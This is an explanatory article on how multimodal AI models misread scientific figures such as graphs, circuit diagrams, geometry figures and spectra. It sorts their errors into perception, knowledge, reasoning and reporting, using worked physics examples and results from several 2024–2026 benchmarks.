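# How AI models go wrong on science questions with images, and which errors matter for trust

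## How a model answers a question about a scientific image

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, and models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Students give them photos of their homework, and researchers paste in graphs, gels, spectra, circuit drawings and molecular structures and ask what they mean. The answers are often right. When one is wrong, the model may have misread the image, got the science wrong, made a mistake in its working, or stated the final answer incorrectly. Users can catch some of these errors much more easily than others.

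### From pixels to words

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one number each for red, green and blue. The model's image encoder first cuts this grid into small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook on such models, describes how the encoder usually processes them. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers, uses learned weights to convert that list into another, and passes all the lists through layers that adjust each one based on the others. This produces "visual tokens", lists of numbers that each represent one small region of the image. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that another component, the projector, converts these tokens into the kind of numbers the language part of the model uses for words, so that the image and question enter the language part as one sequence.

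The model then produces its reply one word (or piece of a word) at a time:

P(reply | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, question) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image, question) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. Most current models write out steps, called the written reasoning or chain of thought, before the final answer. Because these steps feed back in as input, a wrong value in one step becomes a premise for later ones. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language test set, includes a case where two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B misread the same engineering diagram of logic gates. One corrected itself when it reached the top gate and got the answer right, while the other built a coherent solution on the misreading.

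How much detail a model gets from an image depends on the size of the squares. Claude uses squares of 28 × 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, and GPT-6 Astra uses squares of 32 × 32, according to OpenAI. A graph of 800 × 600 pixels therefore becomes 638 visual tokens for Claude and 475 patches for GPT-6 Astra. A digit on its axis, perhaps 12 pixels tall, fills a fraction of one square and shares it with a tick mark and some blank space. Models also shrink very large images before encoding them. Claude models before version 4.7 reduce a 3840 × 2160 scan to 1456 × 819, so a label 20 pixels high shrinks to under 8 pixels. In later versions, it shrinks to about 13.

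*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured what survives this process in Qwen3.8, whose visual tokens each cover 32 × 32 pixels. In one photograph, a shoe has four visible white stripes spanning 63 pixels, or two tokens, and the model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, which adds no information, the stripes spanned eight tokens and the model counted four.

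Sometimes the encoder captures the right information but the language part fails to use it. The same team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier could determine the number of shapes from the visual tokens every time, yet the language part scored 0% whenever there were more shapes than tokens. Both companies warn in their guides that counts and positions may be approximate, and OpenAI adds that its models may struggle with graphs whose lines are distinguished by colour or by being solid, dashed or dotted, as they are in many scientific figures.

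### Four stages at which an answer can fail

A school physics problem can show the stages. A 2 kg block starts from rest on a frictionless surface. A graph of the force on the block against distance is a straight line from 10 N at 0 m to zero at 4 m. How fast is the block moving at 4 m?

The work done on the block is the area under the line, ½ × 4 m × 10 N = 20 J. All of it becomes kinetic energy, ½mv², so ½ × 2 × v² = 20 and v = √20 = 4.47 m/s.

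**Reading the image.** In a perception error, the model misreads or overlooks something visible in the image. Suppose it reads the line as ending at 5 m instead of 4 m. It then calculates the area as ½ × 5 m × 10 N = 25 J and the speed at that point as 5.0 m/s. Every step after the misreading is sound.

**Choosing the law or explanation.** Now suppose the model reads the line correctly but computes the work as force times distance, 10 N × 4 m = 40 J. That formula holds only for a constant force, so the resulting speed of 6.32 m/s is wrong. In a knowledge error like this one, the model reads the image correctly but lacks the needed fact or law, or applies it where it does not hold.

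Questions that ask for an explanation can go wrong here in a subtler way. The block gains 2.96 m/s over the first metre and only 0.14 m/s over the last, both because the force has weakened and because a block that is already fast gains less speed from each joule. The weaker force cuts the gain sevenfold, while the higher speed cuts it only about threefold. A model makes an attribution error if it gets the features and the science right and lists both causes, but wrongly names the higher speed as the main one.

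**Deriving the result.** A model may have the correct kinetic energy of a 2 kg object, 20 J, but write mv² = 20 and get v = √10 = 3.16 m/s. Two different errors can lead to this answer. If the model wrote ½mv² on the line above and then dropped the ½, it made an inference error, which is a faulty step from correct starting points. If it started with mv² as the formula for kinetic energy, the error occurred one stage earlier.

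A model can work out the right answer and still report the wrong one. For example, it may calculate a speed of 4.47 m/s but give "20 m/s" as its final answer, using the number for the work done. It may also select the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question. *Seeing with You* (2026), a paper on multimodal reasoning, labels errors in extracting or formatting the final answer separately from errors in perception, knowledge and reasoning. Other schemes divide errors a little differently; *MMErroR* (2026), for instance, has a category for misunderstanding the question. Reporting also includes the model's stated confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right.

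### What the final number reveals

The answer 6.32 m/s doesn't by itself show where the model went wrong. The model may have read the sloping line correctly and used the wrong formula, or it may have seen a flat line at 10 N, for which force times distance is the right formula. A reminder about variable forces would help in the first case, and a sharper image would help in the second. The written reasoning doesn't always settle which error occurred, since "W = 10 × 4 = 40 J" is consistent with both. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry test set, makes the same criticism of scoring by outcome alone, which doesn't distinguish a failed strategy from one careless step.

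An answer alone does not show where the model went wrong. One way to look for the error is to give the model a correct description of the image in words and ask again. *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) tried this with three models on physics questions. They averaged 96% on text-only questions and between 64% and 89% on questions with images. Accurate descriptions fixed every error that the researchers had attributed to visual processing, though this partly reflects how they had sorted the errors beforehand. The models also misunderstood the problem's context more often when images were present, and descriptions did not reliably fix those errors.

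A model can also read an image correctly and still answer wrongly. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) had models describe and then solve 209 visual puzzles. Of the puzzles they described correctly, the strongest models tested, from the 2026 generation, still got about 9–12% wrong. The researchers do not claim that the description caused the answer, because a model may do part of its computing before it writes the description.

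Now suppose the model misreads the graph as a flat line at 5 N. It calculates the work as 5 × 4 = 20 J and the speed as 4.47 m/s. Both are correct because the true force falls evenly from 10 N to zero, so its average is also 5 N. The areas under the two lines match over the full 4 m, but not over shorter distances. At 2 m, the true graph gives 15 J and 3.87 m/s, while the flat line gives 10 J and 3.16 m/s. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model read the graph correctly, but a second question about the same figure can sometimes expose a misreading.

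*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem related to this kind of luck, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. It counted correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, trying out candidates or recalling a formula it should have derived. Across leading models, these made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that had earned credit. Excluding them can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% and Kimi K3 scored 46.9%, but when only properly derived answers counted, Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0%.

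I would not read all of that as untrustworthy answers, however tempting.

One of the paper's examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, tried nearby candidates and found six with the right product. This skips the number theory, but multiplying the primes proves the answer is correct. The shortcuts that matter for trust are those where other answers could also pass the check.

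### Four questions about trust

How much weight an error deserves depends on how often it occurs, whether it is noticeable, whether asking again removes it, and what harm it does.

The errors in the block problem differ in how easy they are to notice. If the working ends in 4.47 m/s but the answer given is 20 m/s, anyone who reads the working will see the mismatch. An answer of 5.0 m/s looks as sensible as the correct one, so a user has to check the axis to find the mistake. The lucky reading of 5 N gives a correct answer, so a user can't detect the fault from the answer alone.

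Asking again helps with some errors because the choice of each word is partly random. A model that left out the ½ in ½mv² may well include it next time. The encoder is normally not random, so the same image produces the same visual tokens on every attempt. If a digit on the axis is lost in encoding, it is missing every time, and the language part can only guess at it, quite possibly making the same guess. An error that recurs like this is called a systematic error, and getting the same answer five times does not rule it out. Sending an enlarged picture can help, as the striped shoe showed.

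The harm from a wrong speed depends on how someone uses it. An engineer might use it to design a buffer that stops the block at the end of its track. With 5.0 m/s, the engineer plans for 25 J and builds the buffer stronger than necessary. With 3.16 m/s, the engineer plans for 10 J, but the block arrives with 20 J and the buffer may fail.

### Benchmarks and their limits

Most evidence on how often models err comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Researchers put the questions to a model, and then a program or another language model compares its replies with the reference answers. The score is usually the share that match. The 2026 edition of *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) counts 358 benchmarks, 135 of which use language models in the scoring.

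*VisScience* is an early example for the sciences. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it from school questions, 1,000 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an image. They tested 25 models on it. As a control, they also ran some models on the question text alone, which shows how much the image contributes.

| Subject | Best score, 2024 | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o, with image |
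|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 31.1% | 51.7% |
| Physics | 38.2% (GPT-4o) | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 39.6% | 41.6% |

Seeing the image raised GPT-4o's score by twenty percentage points in mathematics but by only 0.2 points in physics. The model may still have used the physics figures, since they may have helped on some questions and misled it on about as many others. But its physics score of 38.2% is very weak evidence of how well it read physics diagrams.

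Multiple-choice questions, which make up 68.4% of VisScience, further complicate the score. A model that solves a share p of four-option questions and guesses randomly on the rest will score p + (1 − p)/4 on average, so one that solves 40% will score about 55%. The options also give hints, since a model that calculates 4.6 m/s can pick 4.47 m/s from the list. *SciVQR* (2026) reports multiple-choice and free answers separately for reasons like these.

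Jiang and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's wrong answers by cause. Reasoning errors were the most common in every subject, at 56.5% in mathematics, 50.1% in physics and 40.6% in chemistry. Misread images accounted for 18.8%, 17.8% and 15.3%, respectively. Gaps in knowledge made up 33.2% in chemistry but only 8.8% in mathematics. These shares leave out misreadings that still led to a correct answer. They also depend on how errors are classified. *Seeing with You* counts a wrong answer as a perception error whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also fails, and a rule like that can change which category an answer falls into.

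Many of the questions come from school and university exams, which causes two problems. Old papers circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. Exam questions also tend to state in words much of what the figure shows. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models the questions from AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, without the diagrams, and the models still got 66.7% right.

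Benchmark scores also go out of date. The models that led VisScience in 2024 are several generations old, and their scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform. Across 18 widely used benchmarks with 23,250 questions, Yuan and colleagues found that twelve models averaged above 90% on almost half the questions, so those questions no longer help distinguish good models from better ones. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore built *LiveK12Bench* from Chinese high-school test papers published in 2026. They added biology to the other three subjects and plan to keep adding new papers. GPT-5 scored 79 out of 100 for its answers alone and 53 when the quality and efficiency of its working were also counted. Some of that drop is a penalty for long-winded working, which takes users longer to read but does not make the answer wrong.

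Reference answers can be wrong too, and this pushes scores down. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit text-only questions from six physics benchmarks. In one case, the scoring program gave zero to a model that answered P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope, although this equals the key's answer, √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The auditors kept only 116 of the 202 questions, so the two scores come from different sets of questions, and the audit may have removed some hard but sound questions along with the faulty ones.

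## Misreading diagrams: geometry figures, circuits, force diagrams and molecules

Misreading a number on an axis is the simplest kind of perception error. In many scientific drawings, a model can read every number and letter correctly and still get the drawing wrong, because the meaning depends on which lines meet, which angle an arc marks, which way an arrow points, or which structure a label line touches.

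### A misreading in each science

Two rays from one point make two angles that add up to 360°, and in a geometry figure a small arc shows which one to measure. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba gave models drawings of several such angles and asked them to rank the angles by size. Claude Opus 4.7 read a 351° angle as about 10°, so it had measured the wrong side of the rays. That error puts one of the largest angles near the start of a smallest-to-largest ranking.

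In physics, the same kind of misreading can lead to a wrong speed. One test question in *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a charged particle entering a magnetic field of width d at right angles to the field's edge. Inside the field, the particle follows a circle of radius r = mv/(qB). The figure labels an angle of 60°, which in the published solution is the angle the particle has turned through when it leaves. Then d = r sin 60°, and v = 2√3qBd/(3m), or about 1.15 qBd/m. A model took the 60° as the angle between the particle's path and the edge of the field. That makes the turn only 30°, so d = r sin 30° and v = 2qBd/m. This speed is 73% too high, although every step after the misreading is correct and the formula has the right units.

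Chemists draw a bond as a solid wedge if it points towards the reader and as a hashed wedge if it points away. In the flavour compound carvone, the arrangement of bonds at one carbon atom distinguishes the (R) form, which smells of spearmint, from its mirror image, the (S) form, which smells of caraway. If a model misreads a solid wedge at that atom as a hashed one in a drawing of (R)-carvone, it will name the compound (S)-carvone and answer "caraway". The molecular formula and molar mass it gives will still be correct, because the two forms share them.

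Biology diagrams often use a thin line to connect a letter to the structure it labels. In a front view of the heart, the aorta arches over the pulmonary artery, so a label line from above may cross the aorta before it ends on the pulmonary artery. A question might ask whether the vessel marked X carries oxygen-rich blood. The answer is no, because the pulmonary artery takes oxygen-poor blood to the lungs. A model that stops at the first vessel the line touches mistakes X for the aorta and answers yes.

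Models actually made the angle and magnetic field errors, while the carvone and heart cases are hypothetical examples. Most of the tests below come from mathematics and physics, and their error rates don't carry over directly to molecules or anatomy.

### Moving the question from the text into the figure

Exam questions often repeat in words what their figures show. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this repetition helps a model. It sorts the wording of 2,612 school-level problems on geometry and functions into three kinds: descriptions of what anyone can see (a triangle with a point D on one side), properties that take a closer look (two lines are parallel), and measurements needed to solve the problem (an angle of 45°). Annotators then wrote six versions of each problem, gradually removing the wording and adding to the diagram any measurement they took out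 of the text.

The scores below are for GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, and for ten college students, on 788 of the problems.

| What the text states | Diagram | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, properties, measurements | Yes | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Descriptions, properties, measurements | No | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Properties, measurements | Yes | 41.4% | 70.9% |
| Measurements | Yes | 34.9% | 61.4% |
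| Properties | Yes, with measurements | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Nothing | Yes, with the whole question | 31.6% | 66.7% |

When annotators deleted text that only repeated what the diagram showed, students' scores fell by 0.3 points and GPT-4V's fell by 13.3. GPT-4V did better with the full text and no diagram than with the diagram and a shorter text. Also moving the measurements from the text into the diagram lowered GPT-4V's score by another 7 points and the students' by 2.6. Zhang and colleagues found that misread diagrams were the main source of GPT-4V's errors. In VisScience, from the same year, faulty reasoning was the main source, but those questions kept their original wording.

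*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did similar work for physics a year later, with 2,000 questions that range from middle school level to the exams PhD students take and include 21 types of diagram. Experts judged that 75% of the questions couldn't be solved without the figure. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 54.9% of all questions right, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 51.9%.

On the questions that needed the figure, o4-mini scored 46.5% with it, 40.5% with a written description in its place, and 29.9% with neither. The descriptions came from o4-mini, so they may contain its own misreadings. With the question and figure combined into one large image, o4-mini fell to 35.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 49.0% to 21.0%. The mistakes o4-mini made included misread values on graphs, misjudged geometric relations and wrongly connected circuits.

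The results from both benchmarks are now dated, since GPT-4V is from 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. SeePhys Pro, built by much of the SeePhys group, applies the MathVerse method to 1,000 physics problems and newer models. In the first of four versions of each problem, the text describes everything. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit or the layout of pulleys, into a figure. The third adds the labels and values to that figure, and the fourth turns the whole question into a single image with a handwritten statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

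| | Text only | Structure in figure | Labels in figure too | One image | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

On average, the models' accuracy fell by 3.0 points when the structure was moved into the figure and by 7.4 when the labels were moved. The students did slightly better with figures than without. The last column shows worst-case accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves in every variant. The 100 students beat all the models on this measure, although three of the models shown beat them on the text version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 200 problems each, so Gemini's 5.5-point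 loss at the labelling step is 11 problems.

Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with figures. GPT-5.4 solved 539 of its 800 problems from the text. With the structure in the figure, it got about 110 of those wrong but solved about 84 that it had failed before. Xiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with random word choice switched on, so some answers would change even if the question stayed the same. Repeating the text version would show how large that effect is. The net loss is safer evidence of the figure's effect, and at the labelling step it is 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Claude Opus 4.7.

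As of late 2026, models still have the same weakness with geometry figures. *TriGeoBench* (2026) takes its questions from Chinese exams and pairs each figure with the drawing code that produces it. It reports that models struggle to recover fine relations, annotations and spatial constraints from the figures.

### Tying a label to the wrong object

To use a label in a figure, the model has to read "T" or "30°" and then work out what it belongs to. In *PhysAlign*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these two steps separately on 986 physics problems, 268 of them from SeePhys. They marked a spot in the figure and asked what was written there and which object or force it referred to.

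GPT-6 Astra read 89.4% of the labels correctly, the best result among ten models, but it matched 13.8% of those labels to the wrong part of the diagram. That error rate was about 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60.3% for the weakest model, Kimi-VL-A3B.

In one problem, a cylinder of mass m slides down a wedge of mass M. Qwen3.5-9B read the M correctly but assigned it to the cylinder. The cylinder loses potential energy mgh as it descends a height h, but the model's assignment would make this Mgh, which is five times too large if the wedge weighs five times as much as the cylinder. The researchers substituted M for m themselves to show the consequence, so the model may not have used the wrong mass in its solution.

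Reading the labels more accurately would fix few of these errors. When Liang and colleagues gave the models the text of the labels, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct assignments rose only from 83.6% to 84.9%. They also tested a simple rule that assigns each label to the nearest marked candidate. It was right on 76.8% of the probes where it could be applied, and Qwen3.5-27B was right on 86.4% of the same probes. But on the 394 probes where the nearest candidate was wrong, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.2%. Crowded drawings, in which a label sits beside one object and belongs to another, are therefore riskier than the average score suggests. Anatomy plates are often like this, which is why they use label lines.

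These rates may be a little too high. In one of the paper's examples, a cable holds up a rod and the letter T marks the tension. The expected answer is the cable, but the tension also acts on the rod, so a model that names the rod may have understood the physics but misunderstood the question.

Even on problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, it assigned 14.5% of the labels incorrectly when Liang and colleagues asked about them in a separate session.

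A model can also match a label to the right object but the wrong moment. *PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a rope makes an angle of 30° at point A and 53° at point B. The model pictured the situation at B correctly but used 30° in the equation for B, which strictly isn't a perception error. To address this, the researchers use a program that records which object, moment and conditions each value applies to. When they turned off this record-keeping, the model read the figures as accurately as before but solved markedly fewer problems.

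### Which lines connect

In a circuit diagram, crossing wires are connected only if a dot marks the crossing. Suppose a 12 V battery drives a current through a 4 Ω resistor and then a 2 Ω resistor. A separate wire from the battery's positive terminal to a lamp crosses the wire between the resistors, with no dot. The current through the resistors is 12/(4 + 2) = 2 A. A model that mistakes the crossing for a junction would connect the positive terminal directly to the point between the resistors. In that circuit, both ends of the 4 Ω resistor are at the same voltage, so no current flows through it, and the current through the 2 Ω resistor is 12/2 = 6 A.

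Recent general-purpose models make this mistake. *VLM-CAD* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models on 122 visually noisy circuit diagrams. The models often took crossings for junctions and miscounted transistors wired in parallel. The test scores connections as 1/log₁₀(10 + K), where K is the amount of editing needed to correct the model's list of connections. A perfect reading scores 1, and a reading with K = 90 still scores 0.5, so a modest difference in score can reflect many wrong connections. All four models scored below Image2Net, a small specialised program that the researchers had trained on 2,268 circuit diagrams. Clean textbook circuits would probably give the general models less trouble.

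Older models had the same problem with flowcharts. According to *FlowExtract* (2026), an evaluation on 13,858 flowcharts found that GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro found the boxes and read their text fairly well, but their F1 scores for the arrows were below 0.30. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are actually in the chart with the share of the chart's arrows that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1.

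### Counting triangles

Chen and colleagues also tested counting. Their program drew rows of outlined shapes, averaging 19 per drawing, from eleven classes, including four types of triangle. It rotated each shape to a random angle and marked equal sides and right angles with the usual signs. A typical question asks how many isosceles triangles or parallelograms there are, and the prompt explains, for instance, that equilateral triangles count as isosceles.

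Claude Opus 4.7 counted the total number of shapes correctly in 193 of 200 drawings. When Chen and colleagues cut out a single shape and asked whether it belonged to a given class, the model was right 95.9% of the time. But it counted the shapes of a given class correctly in only 72.0% of the drawings. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes. They argue that the model loses track of which shapes it has already dealt with, which they call the reference gap.

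The 95.9% supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems. A model that judged 19 shapes independently with 95.9% reliability would get all of them right in only 0.959¹⁹ = 45% of drawings. Claude did much better than that, presumably because many shapes are easy to rule out. But misjudging a small share of shapes could still explain a good part of the missing 28 points.

A second experiment gives better evidence. It used three more copies of every drawing, one with a printed number above each shape, one with the shapes shaded grey and one with faint grid lines. The numbers don't reveal which class a shape belongs to, so they can't raise accuracy by giving away the answer. Numbering still raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average across five models. Shading raised it by only 1.7 points and grid lines lowered it by 4.1, so adding just any marks isn't enough to produce the gain from numbering.

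The models' written reasoning suggests why printing numbers on the shapes helped. On one plain drawing, GPT-5.4 mini referred to shapes by phrases such as "on the left side" and counted an ellipse twice. When the shapes were numbered, it listed the ellipses by label and counted them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its answers to plain drawings and gained only 6 points from the printed numbers, while GPT-5.4 mini, which rarely used any system on plain drawings, gained about 17.

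Claude Opus 4.7 also gained 6 points. Losing track therefore explains at least 6 of the 28 points it was missing, and it still missed the other 22 with the numbers in place. Larger models had the problem too. Numbering helped all six versions of Qwen3-VL, which range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), by between 9.0 and 23.5 points.

Shading helped more with angles than with counting. Filling in the region that the arc marked cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of wrong-side readings from 18.4% to 8.5% and Claude's from 3.3% to 1.7%, but GPT-5.4 mini's stayed at about 13%. Anyone can add a number or some shading to a figure before uploading it, though the right mark depends on the question.

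A model can read a diagram correctly and still give a wrong count. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a low reasoning setting, on diagrams laid out on grids. The model gave the correct number of separate connected parts in all 25 diagrams at every size, up to 12 × 12. It was much worse at counting spanning trees, which are the ways to keep just enough lines to link all the points without making a loop. It got 24 of 25 right on 3 × 4 grids, 12 of 25 on 4 × 5 grids and none on 6 × 6 grids. A full grid of 3 × 3 points has 192 spanning trees and one of 4 × 4 points has 100,352, so counting them takes a long calculation as well as an accurate reading of the diagram. The drop in accuracy is probably due more to the calculation than to the reading.

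### Why models misread drawings

Researchers have proposed several causes besides losing track, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Limited resolution has the most direct support as an explanation. In a circuit diagram, a junction dot 6 pixels wide covers about 28 pixels, but two crossing wires, each 2 pixels thick, already darken about 20 of those. The dot therefore adds only about 8 dark pixels, or 1% of the area of one of the 28 × 28 pixel squares Claude divides an image into. Similarly, solid and hashed wedges in a small molecular drawing differ only by a few gaps one or two pixels wide. Encoding can easily lose differences this small.

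The ResVision team tested this cause directly by enlarging the photograph of the striped shoe and changing nothing else. Chen and colleagues' results on ranking shapes by size are consistent with the same explanation. When two shapes differed by at least a fifth of the full scale, every model ordered them correctly at least 97.5% of the time. For the closest pairs, the rate fell to between 67.5% and 82.2%. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the squares' size, though, because nearly equal shapes are hard for any viewer to compare.

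The second proposed cause is how encoders learn. Many start from training on pictures and captions from the web. For a batch of pairs, training adjusts the encoder so that each image matches its own caption better than the others in the batch. It does this by raising

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar the numbers for image i are to those for caption j, and τ is a scaling factor. Now suppose a batch contains a series circuit and a parallel circuit, both with the caption "a battery and two resistors". The two captions produce the same numbers, so p can't rise above ½ for either image, however well the encoder captures the wiring. Training gives it no reason to keep the difference. It has a strong reason to keep whatever separates a circuit from a cat.

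Encoders trained this way appear to have blind spots. MMVP, a test set listed in Li and colleagues' survey, consists of "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are images that plainly differ but that CLIP, a widely used encoder of this type, turns into nearly the same numbers. Training on the right kind of drawing helps. *Circuit-MLLM* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training on how circuits connect. On a set of circuit tasks, this version scored 57.8% higher than the original in relative terms. It also beat GPT-4o, though that model dates from 2024. In MathVerse, G-LLaVA, which had extra training on 170,000 geometry problems, scored 26.5% on angle questions, compared with 9.7% for the model it was built on. However, it did worse than that model on solid geometry and functions.

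Neither result shows that the encoder is at fault, because the extra training may also have changed how the language part handles such problems. In the ResVision experiment with small shapes in a strip, a simple classifier could recover the number of shapes from the visual tokens, but the language part still got it wrong, which suggests that the fault there was not in the encoder.

The third cause is familiarity with standard textbook drawings, in which string 1 is usually on the left, the triangle stands on its base and an angle that looks like a right angle is one. When a figure differs from the standard version, the model may answer for the standard version anyway. In one case from *SeePhys Pro*, this happened without an image. The text describes an object hanging in a cart from two strings, with string 1 on the right and string 2 on the left. The cart accelerates sideways at twice the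 acceleration of gravity, which is enough to leave one string slack while the other carries a tension of √5 mg. The model worked this out correctly, but then wrote "From the usual labeling in the figure, string 1 is the left string" and chose option A instead of the correct answer, B, C and D.

Xiang and colleagues classed this as an oversimplified force model, because the AI had replaced two strings with one. But the correct options also have a tension of √5 mg in one string and none in the other. Swapping the two labels is enough to turn B, C and D into A.

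Figures not drawn to scale can mislead models in the same way. Suppose a triangle has sides of 5 cm and 6 cm, and the angle between them is labelled 30° but drawn close to 90°. The area is ½ × 5 × 6 × sin 30° = 7.5 cm², but a model that treats the angle as 90° because it looks that way gets 15 cm². Giving the model the drawing code, as *TriGeoBench* does, could make this worse, because the code contains the points' exact coordinates and a model that calculates the angle from them will also get close to 90°.

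The evidence for this third cause so far consists of single cases. Chen and colleagues rotated their shapes to random angles but had no upright set for comparison, and neither MathVerse nor SeePhys Pro pairs a customary figure with an unusual one. Researchers could test this simply by drawing each problem twice with identical labels, either once to scale and once not, or once in the usual orientation and once mirrored, and checking whether models' wrong answers to the second version match the right answers to the first.

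## Misreading data: graphs, spectra, gels, plates and micrographs

In a circuit diagram or a geometry figure, the model has to work out what connects to what. Graphs, spectra and gels add another difficulty, because the answer often depends on exactly where something lies. For example, a curve may pass through 3.1 or 3.4, with no label to show which. The model has to estimate the position, convert it to a quantity and usually calculate with it, so a small misreading can lead to a much larger error in the answer.

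### Reading a value off an axis

To read a point between two tick marks, a person judges how far along the gap it lies. If the marks stand for a and b, and the point lies a fraction f of the way from a to b, its value on an ordinary axis is

a + f(b − a)

and on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is

a × (b/a)ᶠ

A point seven-tenths of the way from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic axis has the value 10⁰·⁷ = 5.0. A model that interpolates linearly gets 7.3, which is 46% too high, even if it locates the point correctly.

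Logarithmic axes also change how a misplaced point affects the reading. Suppose a plot is 600 pixels tall and a model places a point 10 pixels too high, about a third of the width of the squares Claude divides an image into. If the vertical axis is linear and runs from 0 to 60, the reading is 1 unit too high. If it is logarithmic and covers six powers of ten, the reading is 1.26 times the true value, wherever the point lies.

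Reading peaks in a spectrum can require even more precision. Ketones usually absorb infrared light strongly near 1,715 cm⁻¹ and esters near 1,735 cm⁻¹. On an image 800 pixels wide with a linear axis from 4,000 to 400 cm⁻¹, the two peaks are 4.4 pixels apart. In AISLE, a test in which models direct real automated laboratories, some tasks required reading spectra to find an acid's pKa, the pH at which half of its molecules have given up a proton. The best model passed 12 of 18 runs and the worst passed 2, according to the Chinese news report *AI科学家的最后一关* (DeepTech深科技, 2026).

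Where curves cross, a model can make a larger error by following the wrong one than by misjudging a position on the right one. The solubility curves of potassium nitrate and table salt cross at about 24 °C. At 60 °C, 100 g of water dissolves about 110 g of potassium nitrate but only 37 g of salt. A model that followed the wrong curve after the crossing would answer 37 g for potassium nitrate, and reading the axis more carefully wouldn't correct the error.

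Models can now read everyday charts, according to *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026). The study gave Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 standard tests designed to measure how well people read charts. Prompts written specially to improve chart reading made no significant difference. Scientific plots are harder to read because the reader often has to work out a slope, an intercept or a ratio of distances that isn't printed on the plot.

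### How a misreading grows: diffusion and melting

Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) built *MaterialFigBENCH*, a set of 137 materials science problems that need a figure, based on university textbooks. They redrew the figures and replaced most material names with symbols such as "MA", so that a model couldn't answer by recalling a material's properties. The model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from options. Where an answer depends on reading a position in the figure, experts set a range of acceptable values.

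One problem shows how fast atoms of metal A spread through metal B at different temperatures. The diffusion coefficient D measures this speed, and it depends on the absolute temperature T through the Arrhenius equation:

D = D₀ exp(−Q/RT)

Here R is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K), Q is the activation energy, which sets how strongly D depends on temperature, and D₀ is a constant of the material. Taking logarithms to base 10 gives

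log₁₀ D = log₁₀ D₀ − (Q/2.303R) × (1/T)

A plot of log₁₀ D against 1/T is a straight line. Its slope gives Q and its height at 1/T = 0 gives D₀, and the answer must include both.

The experts read log₁₀ D as −12.7 to −12.8 at 1/T = 0.0008 per kelvin (1,250 K), and as −15.7 to −15.8 at 0.0011 (909 K). The midpoints give a slope of −3.0/0.0003 = −10,000 K, so Q is about 191 kJ/mol and D₀ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s.

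Even the experts' small uncertainty affects D₀ much more than Q. Yoshitake and colleagues accepted 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol for Q, about 3% either way. For D₀ they accepted 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, so the highest acceptable value is more than four times the lowest. Finding D₀ requires extending the line far beyond the plotted points to 1/T = 0, so a slight change in slope changes D₀ a lot.

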